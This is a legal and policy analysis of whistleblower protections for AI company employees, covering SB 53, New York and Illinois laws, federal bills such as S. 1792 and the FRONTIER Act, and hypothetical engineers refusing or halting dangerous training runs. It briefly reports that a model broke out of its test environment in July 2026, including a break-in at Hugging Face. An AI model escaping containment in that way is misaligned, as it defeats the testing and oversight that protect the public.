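| Illinois, AI law | Covered employees of frontier developers | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | No | No |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | Employees generally | Yes | Yes, on a good-faith belief that taking part would break the law | No |
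| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors and others | Only if it defeats the purpose of EU rules | No | No |
| EU workplace safety directive | Workers | Not its subject | Yes, in serious, imminent and unavoidable danger | Possibly, if no superior is available |

### Use of the laws in 2026

It isn't clear whether any AI company employee has yet complained or sued under SB 53. Employees' reports to the attorney general are exempt from public records requests, and a company can settle a dispute privately. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish anonymized information about these reports each year, which should give the first official indication of how much employees use the law. The annual report only has to cover disclosures, so it won't count refusals to do dangerous work.

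The New York and Illinois AI laws do not take effect until January 2027, but Section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act were already available to employees of AI companies in those states in 2026. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for reports of AI Act breaches in November 2025, about eight months before Article 87 took effect. During those months, the directive protected people who used the channel only if their report fell within one of its other fields, such as product safety.

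The first review of SB 53 may not resolve the question of who is protected. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department isn't required to review the definition of a covered employee.

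## Federal bills on AI whistleblowers

An AI employee's right to refuse work depends largely on which state they work in, and a federal statute could remove that difference. Members of Congress have proposed several since May 2025, but none seems to have become law by early December 2026. The proposals written for AI employees mostly protect reporting. The clearest protection for refusing work is in a bill about federal contractors that doesn't mention AI. No proposal protects an employee who stops a job for everyone working on it.

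### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S. 1792 (U.S. Congress, 2025), on May 15, 2025, with five cosponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, including a contractor who tests a diagnostic model for a hospital. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers only some employees of frontier developers.

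These people could report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with developing, deploying or using AI
- a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security
- a security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone to steal state-of-the-art AI

A reasonable belief is enough, so an employee who makes an honest, reasonable mistake is still protected. The employee can report to a regulator, the attorney general, law enforcement, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the list doesn't include journalists or the public.

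The federal bill would cover warnings about dangers that are less than catastrophic, such as a model that might kill five people. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that SB 53 protects warnings about a danger only if it is catastrophic.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department under the procedure that Congress wrote for airline workers, which includes the contributing-factor test. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. An employee who won would get the job back, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages and legal fees. Companies could not use contracts or arbitration agreements to take these rights away.

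The bill allows employees to sue for several years after the retaliation, but only if they complained to the Labor Department first. It sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, so the airline procedure's 90-day limit would presumably apply. An employee who had heard only about the longer limit could lose the claim by waiting four months to complain.

The bill doesn't protect halting work itself. It forbids punishing someone for a "lawful act" done "in providing information" or in helping an investigation, and an engineer who declines to start a training run has done neither. The engineer's explanation to a supervisor could be protected, so the dispute would be similar to one under SB 53, though the bill covers a wider range of dangers.

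The protection covers an employee who takes a concern to a colleague with authority to "terminate the misconduct". That includes asking the colleague to end a run, but it doesn't protect an employee who ends the run themselves.

### A proposal to protect refusals

In July 2026, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders who raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, published an analysis of the bill titled *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill and want Congress to strengthen it before passing it. One of their amendments would forbid retaliation against a person for "refusing to obey any directive" that the person reasonably believes would require them to violate federal law or a state law related to AI. They take the idea from the statute that already protects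 federal employees who refuse unlawful orders.

If a manager in San Francisco told an engineer to release a model without a safeguard required by the company's frontier AI framework, the order would appear to break state law, because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. California's general whistleblower statute would protect the engineer for refusing only if the order was actually illegal, as the case of the county official who refused to approve septic systems showed. Under the proposed clause, a reasonable belief that the order was illegal would be enough. This would improve protection for California engineers, who often can't know which exceptions the company's lawyers have found in the framework.

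The clause applies only to unlawful orders. No federal statute forbids a company to train a dangerous model, so the clause would mostly cover orders that violate state law. If Congress also blocked state AI laws, the clause would cover few orders. It wouldn't protect an engineer who interrupts a run that nobody has ordered them to continue, because the engineer hasn't refused an order. Like most refusal statutes, it also doesn't cover stopping other people's work.

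Congress could extend S. 1792 to protect refusals as well as reports without much new drafting. New York already protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and S. 1792 uses nearly the same phrase for reports. Employers would object that any engineer with a theory about AI risk could then refuse assignments without being fired. The word "specific" should exclude most such cases, because a general fear of advanced AI isn't evidence about a particular model, but it is unclear how strictly courts would read the word.

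Gitau and colleagues also want Congress to delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that it makes the employee show both that the danger exists and that the company's response was inadequate. No statute or case defines an appropriate response, so courts could take years to settle what it means. Meanwhile, a company could point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and claim that the employee's report wasn't protected.

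The double burden may be a bit lighter than they suggest. The bill also protects reports of conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" is a violation, so the employee doesn't have to prove that the response was inadequate, only that it was reasonable to think so. But requiring an inadequate response causes another problem for early warnings. An engineer who sees an alarming test result and tells a manager the same afternoon is reporting a danger before the company has had a chance to respond. Read literally, there is no inadequate response to report yet. The people most likely to want a run halted are in this position.

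An employee who reports that someone could steal a model's weights would have a simpler claim than one who reports that the model could help kill people, because the security clause has no similar condition.

**What a fired AI employee would recover.** Several of the other amendments concern the size of the loss. One would add equity to the definition of back pay. AI companies pay much of their staff's income in equity, and it is unsettled whether back pay includes unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median engineer pay at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, 44% to 57% of it in equity. If the rest is salary and double back pay covers only salary, an engineer out of work for a year would recover between about $480,000 and $620,000. That is roughly one year's total pay, with nothing for shares that would have vested in later years, which could be worth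 several times the engineer's salary.

Equity can also put pressure on employees after they leave. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

Many AI researchers also need their employer to sponsor their visa, so being fired can mean having to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues propose treating the withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation and letting the employee stay and work while the complaint is pending. They would let a court or agency protect the employee's job early in the case, and would presume retaliation if the punishment came within 90 days of the protected act. They would fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation and make deliberate retaliation by individuals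 a crime.

S. 1792 protects independent contractors, but like SB 53, it may not cover researchers employed by the outside organizations that test models before release. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone a company has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

### The defense bill amendment

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons of Delaware tried a faster route by filing a nearly identical version of S. 1792 as an amendment, SA 6115, to the defense bill that Congress passes every year. In August, Sayidali and colleagues called this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. It isn't clear whether the Senate has voted on the amendment or whether the final defense bill will include it. The amendment presumably leaves out refusals, as S. 1792 does, in which case adopting it wouldn't change the position of employees who halt work.

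### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 2, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The draft would create federal duties for frontier developers and block some state AI laws. Section 113 copies much of S. 1792, including who is covered, the process for filing complaints with the Labor Department, and double back pay.

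The main difference is what employees can report. Section 113 defines an AI violation only as a violation of federal law related to AI, and drops the clauses on danger and security lapses. An employee with evidence that a lawful model is dangerous would seem to have no protection.

But the drafters added a cross-reference that may bring back some of what they removed, and may even protect refusals. Section 113 also covers "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the statute for federal employees:

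1. Paragraph (8) of 5 U.S.C. 2302(b) protects federal employees who disclose, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.
2. Paragraph (9) protects, among other things, refusing to obey an order that would require breaking a law, rule or regulation.
3. Section 113 then protects "carrying out such conduct with respect to" a supervisor. Declining a supervisor's unlawful order fits those words quite well.

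On this reading, an engineer who refused an order to ignore the company's framework could have a federal claim, because the draft would also require large developers to comply with their frameworks. A company would reply that the two paragraphs concern government employees, so nothing a private engineer does can be conduct "under" them. It could also cite the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, which describes section 113 as protecting people who report violations of federal AI law and mentions neither danger nor refusal. Courts give such summaries limited weight, but this one suggests the sponsors didn't think they were creating a right to refuse. If they want one, the safest course is to write it into the section.

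Even if the cross-reference works, paragraph (9) protects employees who refuse an order that "would" require a violation. An engineer who was reasonably mistaken about the law could therefore lose a retaliation claim, as in California.

### The FRONTIER Act and emergency orders

In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925 (U.S. Congress, 2026). It keeps the duties on transparency and outside assessment and gives the Commerce Secretary a strong new power to halt AI work. The introduced text has no section on retaliation.

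The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk has roughly the same meaning as in SB 53. The process would work like this:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
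2. The order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
3. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it by making new findings.
4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The suspension stays in force meanwhile unless the court decides otherwise. Apart from constitutional claims, courts can't review a provisional order before there is a final one.
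5. Violating an order costs up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts separately. A person who violates one willfully faces up to ten years in prison.

This is a power to stop work for everyone, but a cabinet secretary holds it, and the company's staff can't trigger it. In Sweden, by contrast, a safety representative stops the job and the regulator reviews the decision afterwards.

The Secretary would need information to use the power, much of it from inside the companies. The bill provides some of this by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It also requires the largest companies to hire licensed outside assessors, who must alert the Secretary within 72 hours if they conclude that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

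The bill would require the Commerce Department to set up a confidential way for any "member of the public" to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. An employee could presumably use it, but only after an incident has happened. Only large developers can use the bill's separate channel for reporting catastrophic risk, so an engineer who thinks that a model still in training will be dangerous has no designated place to report that concern. The department must review developers' reports, but only "may" review the public's.

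The bill would not stop a company from firing the engineer if it identified them. In California, SB 53 might help, because it protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk to a federal authority. In a state without such a law, the engineer might have no claim. The bill does not protect the assessors' staff either.

The gap is strangest after the Secretary has issued an order. The order binds the company and anyone who knows about it and acts "in concert or participation" with the company, which could easily include the engineers who run the model. If a manager tells an engineer to keep a suspended run going, the engineer might go to prison for obeying, but the bill gives no protection for refusing.

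State law would probably protect an employee who refused to violate an emergency order. California, New York, Illinois and Texas all give some protection to employees who refuse to commit a crime, and most courts that recognize a public policy exception to at-will employment would probably apply it here. This would be one of the legally safest refusals an AI employee could make, but it would come only after the government had decided to halt the work, when the employee's own judgment about the danger matters least.

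Obernolte and Trahan's June draft had a retaliation section, so adding one to the FRONTIER Act would be easy. The bill doesn't explain why the section was left out.

### The contractors bill

The *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) has come much closer to passing than any of the AI bills. It would amend the two statutes that protect employees of federal contractors and grantees who report wrongdoing, one covering the Defense Department and NASA and the other covering most other agencies.

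The House version would forbid retaliation against anyone who refuses an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation connected with a federal contract or grant. It would cover contractors, subcontractors and grantees, their current and former employees, and people who work for the government under personal services contracts. No one could waive these rights, and federal officials would have no authority to ask a contractor to retaliate.

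The bill had not become law by December 1, 2026. The Senate passed its version, S. 4631, on May 21 (Congressional Record, 2026), and the House unanimously passed H.R. 5578 on July 20 (National Whistleblower Center, 2026). Despite its title, FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* explains that the chambers had passed different texts and still had to reconcile them. Unlike the Senate version, the House version leaves out contractors for the intelligence agencies.

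The House then took up the Senate's bill with amendments. Newsroom America's *House Returns Monday to Vote on Whistleblower, Transplant and Boxing Bills* (2026) listed it for November 30 under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The House postponed the vote after a member objected that there was no quorum, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). If the House passes an amended version, the Senate must agree to the changes before the bill goes to the president. Neither chamber has recorded any opposition to the bill itself, so it could still pass quickly, but it will lapse if Congress doesn't finish by January 3, 2027.

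The bill would reach any AI company with a federal contract, subcontract or grant. In July 2025, the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though some of these may have ended since. The bill protects "an employee of a contractor", a phrase that isn't limited to people who work on the contract. An OpenAI researcher who never touched government work could be covered for as long as OpenAI was a contractor.

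The researcher's right to refuse is much narrower. It covers only orders that would require breaking a law "related to" a contract or grant. An engineer who refuses to falsify test results for a model the Defense Department is buying would probably be protected. One who refuses to train a commercial model because it could help someone make a biological weapon probably wouldn't be, since no law forbids the training and it has no connection with a contract. The case of a framework violation is less clear. It breaks state law, and if the government is buying the model, the engineer can argue that the law relates to the contract.

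The bill protects a person who reports wrongdoing based on a reasonable belief, even if that belief is mistaken. The refusal clause doesn't mention belief, so it may protect a person who refuses an order only if the order is actually unlawful.

The reporting half may matter more to AI employees than its title suggests. It covers "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and the danger doesn't have to relate to a contract. The contractor statutes already protect such reports to members of Congress, inspectors general and certain managers. Sayidali and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned the government that a model might break out of its test environment, as a model did in July 2026. If OpenAI was a federal contractor at the time and the employee chose the right recipient, these statutes might well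 have covered the warning, but they would not have protected an employee who shut the test down.

Under the contractor statutes, a worker complains to the agency's inspector general rather than to OSHA, and has three years to do so. The worker can sue in federal court if the agency denies relief or hasn't decided within 210 days.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Reporting a danger that breaks no law | Refusing work | Stopping work for others |
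| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Introduced May 2025 | Yes, if the employer failed to respond appropriately | No | No |
| The same bill with the July 2026 amendments | Suggested by two nonprofits | Yes | Yes, on a reasonable belief that the order breaks federal law or state AI law | No |
| Great American AI Act, section 113 | Discussion draft | Perhaps, through a cross-reference | Perhaps, if the order is unlawful | No |
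| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026 | No | No | No; the Commerce Secretary could order a halt |
| Contractors bill | Both chambers passed different versions | Yes, for staff of federal contractors and grantees | Yes, if the order breaks a law related to a contract or grant | No |

Other proposals circulated in autumn 2026, including a leaked draft from Anthropic and a framework from Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee. It is uncertain whether either would protect employees.

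### Preemption of state employee protections

Both of Obernolte's texts would preempt, or override, some state AI laws. S. 1792 has no preemption clause, so it would add to state protections without replacing them.

The June draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development includes training a model, evaluating it and deciding whether to release it. Generally applicable laws and state common-law remedies would survive. The clause would expire after three years, while the retaliation ban in section 113 has no expiry date.

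California's general whistleblower statute, New York's section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act would clearly survive because they apply to employers of every kind. The employee sections of SB 53 and the Illinois AI law are less certain to survive. A company could argue that they apply only to frontier developers and are part of statutes about model development. An employee could answer that a ban on retaliation regulates how a company treats its staff and doesn't affect how it trains a model. The employee seems to have the better argument, but the draft doesn't resolve the question, and an employee deciding whether to report can't wait for a court to do so. Adding a sentence to the draft that preserves state employment protections would settle it.

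The FRONTIER Act preempts less, barring states only from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing information about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and reporting incidents to the government. A ban on retaliation doesn't fall naturally into any of these, since it protects disclosures by employees and the bill covers disclosures by developers. SB 53's rule that companies must send monthly updates to whoever used the internal channel might be more exposed to preemption, because it requires developers to disclose information about risk. The preemption clause has no expiry date.

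Preemption could also indirectly weaken state protection for refusals. The argument that a California engineer can refuse to break the company's framework depends on SB 53, which requires companies to comply with their frameworks. If federal law displaced that requirement, breaking a framework would no longer violate state law. But California's general statute also covers violations of federal law, and both federal texts contain their own duty to comply with a framework, so the refusal argument could rest on federal law instead. If the federal duty took effect before 2028, when Illinois's own framework duty begins, the argument would also extend to Illinois.

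The FRONTIER Act's framework duty starts up to a year after enactment, but its preemption clause has no delay. If the "new" obligations it preempts include those already in SB 53, companies could go up to a year with no legal duty to follow their frameworks, and engineers would have no violation to cite. If "new" covers only laws passed after the Act, SB 53 would continue to apply during that time.

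New York engineers stand to lose the least protection, because section 740 would still cover them if they refused work over danger to the public, even if no AI law forbids it.

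## Halting work inside an AI company

Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer starts and monitors training runs. Between two runs, the company tests the model, and the results suggest it could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. The company's safety group reviews the results, decides the planned safeguards will work, and recommends continuing. The engineer thinks the group is wrong and the model endangers the public.

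### One engineer, three choices

The engineer could report the danger to a manager and then to a public authority, refuse to start the next run, or wait until the run is under way and shut it down. In each case, the company fires them the next day. No court has ruled on facts like these, so the results in the table are predictions.

| What the engineer does | California | New York | S. 1792, if Congress enacts it |
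| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports the danger | Probably wins if SB 53 covers the engineer's job; otherwise needs a broken law to report | Probably wins | Probably wins, if it was reasonable to think the company's response inadequate |
| Refuses to start the next run | Probably loses, unless the run would really break the law | Probably wins | Probably loses, because the bill covers only the explanation |
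| Shuts down a run already going | Almost certainly loses | Probably loses | Almost certainly loses |

Ganz and Koch explain in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the California law protects any employee who reports that a company has violated it, but only employees responsible for critical safety incidents are protected when they report the danger itself. An engineer who just keeps runs going may fall outside that group. Such an engineer would do better to report a broken rule, such as the company skipping a test that its framework required, than to describe what the model can do.

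Even an engineer covered by SB 53 may need a second claim to get any money. The law doesn't expressly authorize compensation for lost income or distress, as two whistleblower lawyers point out in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). The engineer would probably also sue under California's older law against firings that violate public policy, which allows damages.

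Under S. 1792, the safety group's review would be the main obstacle to protecting the engineer. The bill protects reports that a company failed to respond appropriately to a danger, and this company can show that it considered the test results and planned safeguards. The engineer would need to reasonably believe that the response was inadequate, so the engineer's reasons for disagreeing with the group matter as much as the test results.

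The two states differ most on refusing to start the run. New York protects a refusal based on a reasonable belief that the activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, and test results for a particular model are specific. The company can't defend itself by saying it fired the engineer for refusing, because the statute protects refusing. It would have to argue that the engineer's belief was unreasonable, and would show the jury the safety group's review.

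In California, by contrast, the refusal is the company's best defense unless the engineer can show that the run would break the law. That is hard to show if the framework leaves the decision to the company's leaders. S. 1792 would do little to protect the refusal, but it wouldn't weaken an engineer's protection in New York, since it doesn't override state law.

None of these laws mentions shutting down a run, so the engineer would have to persuade a court that the company fired them for an earlier report.

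### Why a shutdown is so hard to defend

The run and the computers belong to the company, and courts have long been less willing to protect workers who take control of an employer's property. In *NLRB v. Fansteel Metallurgical Corp.* (1939), the Supreme Court held that a company could fire workers who had occupied two of its factory buildings, even though the company had violated labor law before the occupation. An engineer who ends a run doesn't occupy anything but, unlike a worker who only declines a task, overrides the owner's decision about how to use its equipment.

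A shutdown may also break the company's access rules. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists "improper system access" and "bypassing access controls" as examples of misconduct, so an engineer who used someone else's credentials to stop a run would have committed misconduct that the same policy tells staff to report. Criminal law could also apply. California forbids knowingly disrupting computer services without permission, with an exception for acts reasonably necessary to an employee's work. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who deleted backups and disabled systems before quitting, although his job gave him full access to them. He wasn't trying to prevent harm, so a prosecutor might well treat an engineer worried about safety differently.

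The company could also defend the firing as a response to insubordination. It would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer even if the engineer had not written to a manager that morning. Such evidence is usually hard to produce, but not in this case, because almost any company would fire an employee who cut off a major training run without permission.

An engineer whose normal duties include stopping runs is in a better position. On-call engineers routinely stop and restart runs when machines fail. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in about two months when Meta trained its OPT-175B model. If the company lets the on-call engineer stop a run over a faulty chip, it can't claim that stopping one over a test result was unauthorized access. It could still claim that the engineer misused their authority, but that is a dispute about judgment and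 much easier to defend against.

### Rules written for physical danger

OSHA's refusal rule and similar statutes are designed for workers who can point to the hazard. In *Whirlpool*, for example, maintenance workers Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell refused to step onto a mesh screen that a colleague had fallen through twelve days earlier. An AI company engineer's situation differs in almost every respect that matters under those rules, including that the people in danger are strangers outside the workplace.

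The danger is also uncertain. A model with a 1% chance of contributing to 1,000 deaths accounts for ten expected deaths, more than most workplace hazards. But 99 times out of 100 those deaths don't occur, so a court would usually hear the engineer's case after no harm had occurred. If the legal test is whether a reasonable person would see "a real danger", it is unclear how a court should treat a small chance of a very large harm.

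Experts disagree more about AI risk than about the safety of wire mesh. In the nuclear industry, protection ends once managers have investigated and explained why the work is safe. If a court adopted that approach for AI companies, the engineer in the scenario could lose protection before refusing, because the safety group has already reviewed the results. The approach makes more sense when an inspection can settle the question than when the company's experts and the engineer are interpreting the same ambiguous test.

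Refusing may not delay the work at an AI company, because a single colleague can type the command instead. Whirlpool's foreman would have had to find other men willing to walk on the screen. An Ontario employer must tell the next worker that somebody has refused the job, and an AI company could easily do the same by attaching the refusal to the run's record. A colleague who reads it before starting the run might still go ahead, but would know that somebody had refused.

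### What AI companies promise their staff

OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against anyone for raising a concern in good faith or for "refusing to participate in misconduct". Misconduct includes breaking company policies as well as the law, so the policy as written protects more refusals than California's statute does. It also applies to contractors and other outside staff.

But the policy separates "AI safety concerns" from misconduct, and its promise about refusing work mentions only misconduct. An engineer who thinks a run is dangerous, even though it follows the rules, can raise the concern, but the policy doesn't promise that they can refuse the work. The policy lists noncompliance with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but it also lists "intentional violations" of AI safety policies as misconduct. An engineer who refuses to knowingly break the framework therefore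 has a decent argument that the promise applies.

Under the policy, someone who reports misconduct should get an acknowledgment within two business days and an update within 30 days, but there is no deadline for responding to safety concerns. The compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right decision makers acted on sufficient information, not whether they were right. It can then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, the internal safety group or a committee of the board. The policy doesn't pause the work in the meantime or give any employee the power to pause it.

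The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, called OpenAI's revised Raising Concerns Policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that the revision fully or partly adopted 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. AIWI still found no way to appeal and no commitment to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires. The policy doesn't limit who can use the anonymous channel, and AIWI suggests that OpenAI may be treating all its employees as covered by SB 53. That interpretation wouldn't bind a court, but an engineer could cite it.

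Anthropic's promises are about reporting. Its *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) noted that the company had no public whistleblower policy in November 2025. Anthropic has since published one that covers only suspected breaches of the scaling policy. According to AIWI, the policy seems to let outside research partners and evaluators use the channel, which would make it broader than SB 53 in that respect. AIWI's summary doesn't mention any right to refuse or pause work.

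As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblower policies. In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew thought OpenAI's revision could pressure other companies to follow.

Google DeepMind staff in Britain who were trying to unionize over military contracts wanted an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds, according to Fortune (2026). Their campaign included plans for "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on products such as Gemini. Google declined to recognize the unions in May 2026 but offered talks (Morningstar, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). Under a right based on conscience, employees would only need to object sincerely and would not have to prove that the work was dangerous. However, it would do less for the public than a right to halt dangerous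 work, because the company could give the work to someone who didn't object.

These promises may be hard to enforce in court. AIWI points out that at-will disclaimers, which can make such promises unenforceable, are standard at US technology companies. It also cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. Most people probably try their employer first, so this figure doesn't show that reporting internally is more dangerous than going to a regulator.

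### Equity, exit agreements and visas

Daniel Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI over its exit terms in 2024 showed how a company can pressure staff without firing them. When the terms became public, OpenAI said it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign, according to Futurism. It later released former employees from the agreements. Jacob Hilton, a former employee, credited the company for this but said staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

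In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements could penalize workers for raising concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower awards (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*). According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements.

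Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter the month before, called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to TechRepublic, they called for no enforcement of non-disparagement agreements, an anonymous way to raise concerns, a culture of open criticism, and no retaliation. All four demands concern speaking, and the signers didn't ask for the power to halt work.

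Vested shares belong to the employee, so taking them away is conspicuous. Unvested shares disappear automatically when the job ends, without the company having to threaten anyone. The expected-loss formula used earlier for a technician multiplies the chance of retaliation by the loss that any award is likely to leave uncovered, and it shows how much difference vesting makes.

A hypothetical engineer earns a salary of $280,000 and another $280,000 in shares vesting each year, roughly in line with self-reported pay at Anthropic, and has three years of shares left to vest. If the company fires the engineer and the engineer is out of work for a year, the loss is $280,000 in salary and $840,000 in shares, or $1,120,000. This example again uses invented probabilities of 30% for retaliation and 25% for winning.

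| What the law provides | Loss if fired | Recovered after winning | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $1,120,000 | $0 | $336,000 |
| Back pay on salary only | $1,120,000 | $280,000 | $315,000 |
| Double back pay on salary only | $1,120,000 | $560,000 | $294,000 |
| Double back pay that includes that year's shares | $1,120,000 | $1,120,000 | $252,000 |
| A court order that puts the engineer back at work after three months | $140,000 | $70,000 | $36,750 |

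Back pay that covers only salary reduces the engineer's expected loss by only about 6%. Getting the engineer back to work quickly reduces it by almost 90%, because the shares keep vesting. SB 53's provision on early court orders may therefore help AI staff more than its other remedies, if judges grant such orders.

The loss would be smaller for an engineer who found a new job within weeks and got a new grant of shares, as many could. It would be larger if the company's value rose before the lost shares would have vested. An engineer who shuts down a run might face a 90% chance of being fired and a 5% chance of winning a legal claim. If back pay covered only salary, the expected loss would be about $995,000, more than three times the expected loss from refusing.

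An engineer on an H-1B visa, which ties a skilled worker to a sponsoring employer, generally has up to 60 days after losing the job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Under S. 1792, the engineer would have to wait 180 days for the Labor Department to act before suing. An engineer with a good claim might therefore have to pursue it from abroad, and might win reinstatement only after losing the right to work in the United States.

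### Disputed dismissals in 2026

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026. She had opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. The company says it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. She denies discriminating against anyone. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also says the firing was unrelated to any issue she raised. Sayidali and colleagues stress that it came within weeks of her objections, which included concerns about child safety. They add that almost no one can prove it was retaliation.

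Even if she could prove she was fired for objecting, the firing might have been lawful in California unless she had also raised a legal violation, because sexual content in a chatbot isn't a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. New York protects reports of danger to public health, so an employee there would have had a better argument.

The dispute in October was about contact with outsiders. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

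The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, described in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers feared that the firings had already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. OpenAI hasn't given details of what they shared, so outsiders can't judge which account is right.

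Even if the researchers' account is true, the law would be hard for them to use. SB 53 and S. 1792 protect disclosures to government bodies and to certain people inside the company, and an independent evaluator is neither. OpenAI's policy also promises protection for reports to "an outside authority", but this means a government body. The researchers would have a stronger case if they argued that OpenAI punished them for concerns they had raised with colleagues or managers.

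A former xAI engineer says the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot Grok. He sued in California state court in June 2026, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He now heads an AI safety think tank (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026)). All these disputes concern speech, and no AI company employee seems to have gone to court over refusing to start a run or shutting one down.

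### Should the law protect halts?

The main argument for protecting employees who halt work is that reporting a danger can take too long. A run continues until someone acts on the report, and some dangers develop faster than a committee can meet. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations after the July break-out while they added monitoring and safeguards. The companies themselves thought pausing was the right response once the harm had happened. An engineer who saw the warning signs a day earlier would have needed either a quick decision from management or the courage to halt the work alone.

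Without a right to refuse, an employee who has lost the argument inside the company can carry on or leave. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher in Huamani's article, resigned in September and accused his former employers of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people. But a resignation doesn't stop any work, and the company loses someone who would have objected to the next run.

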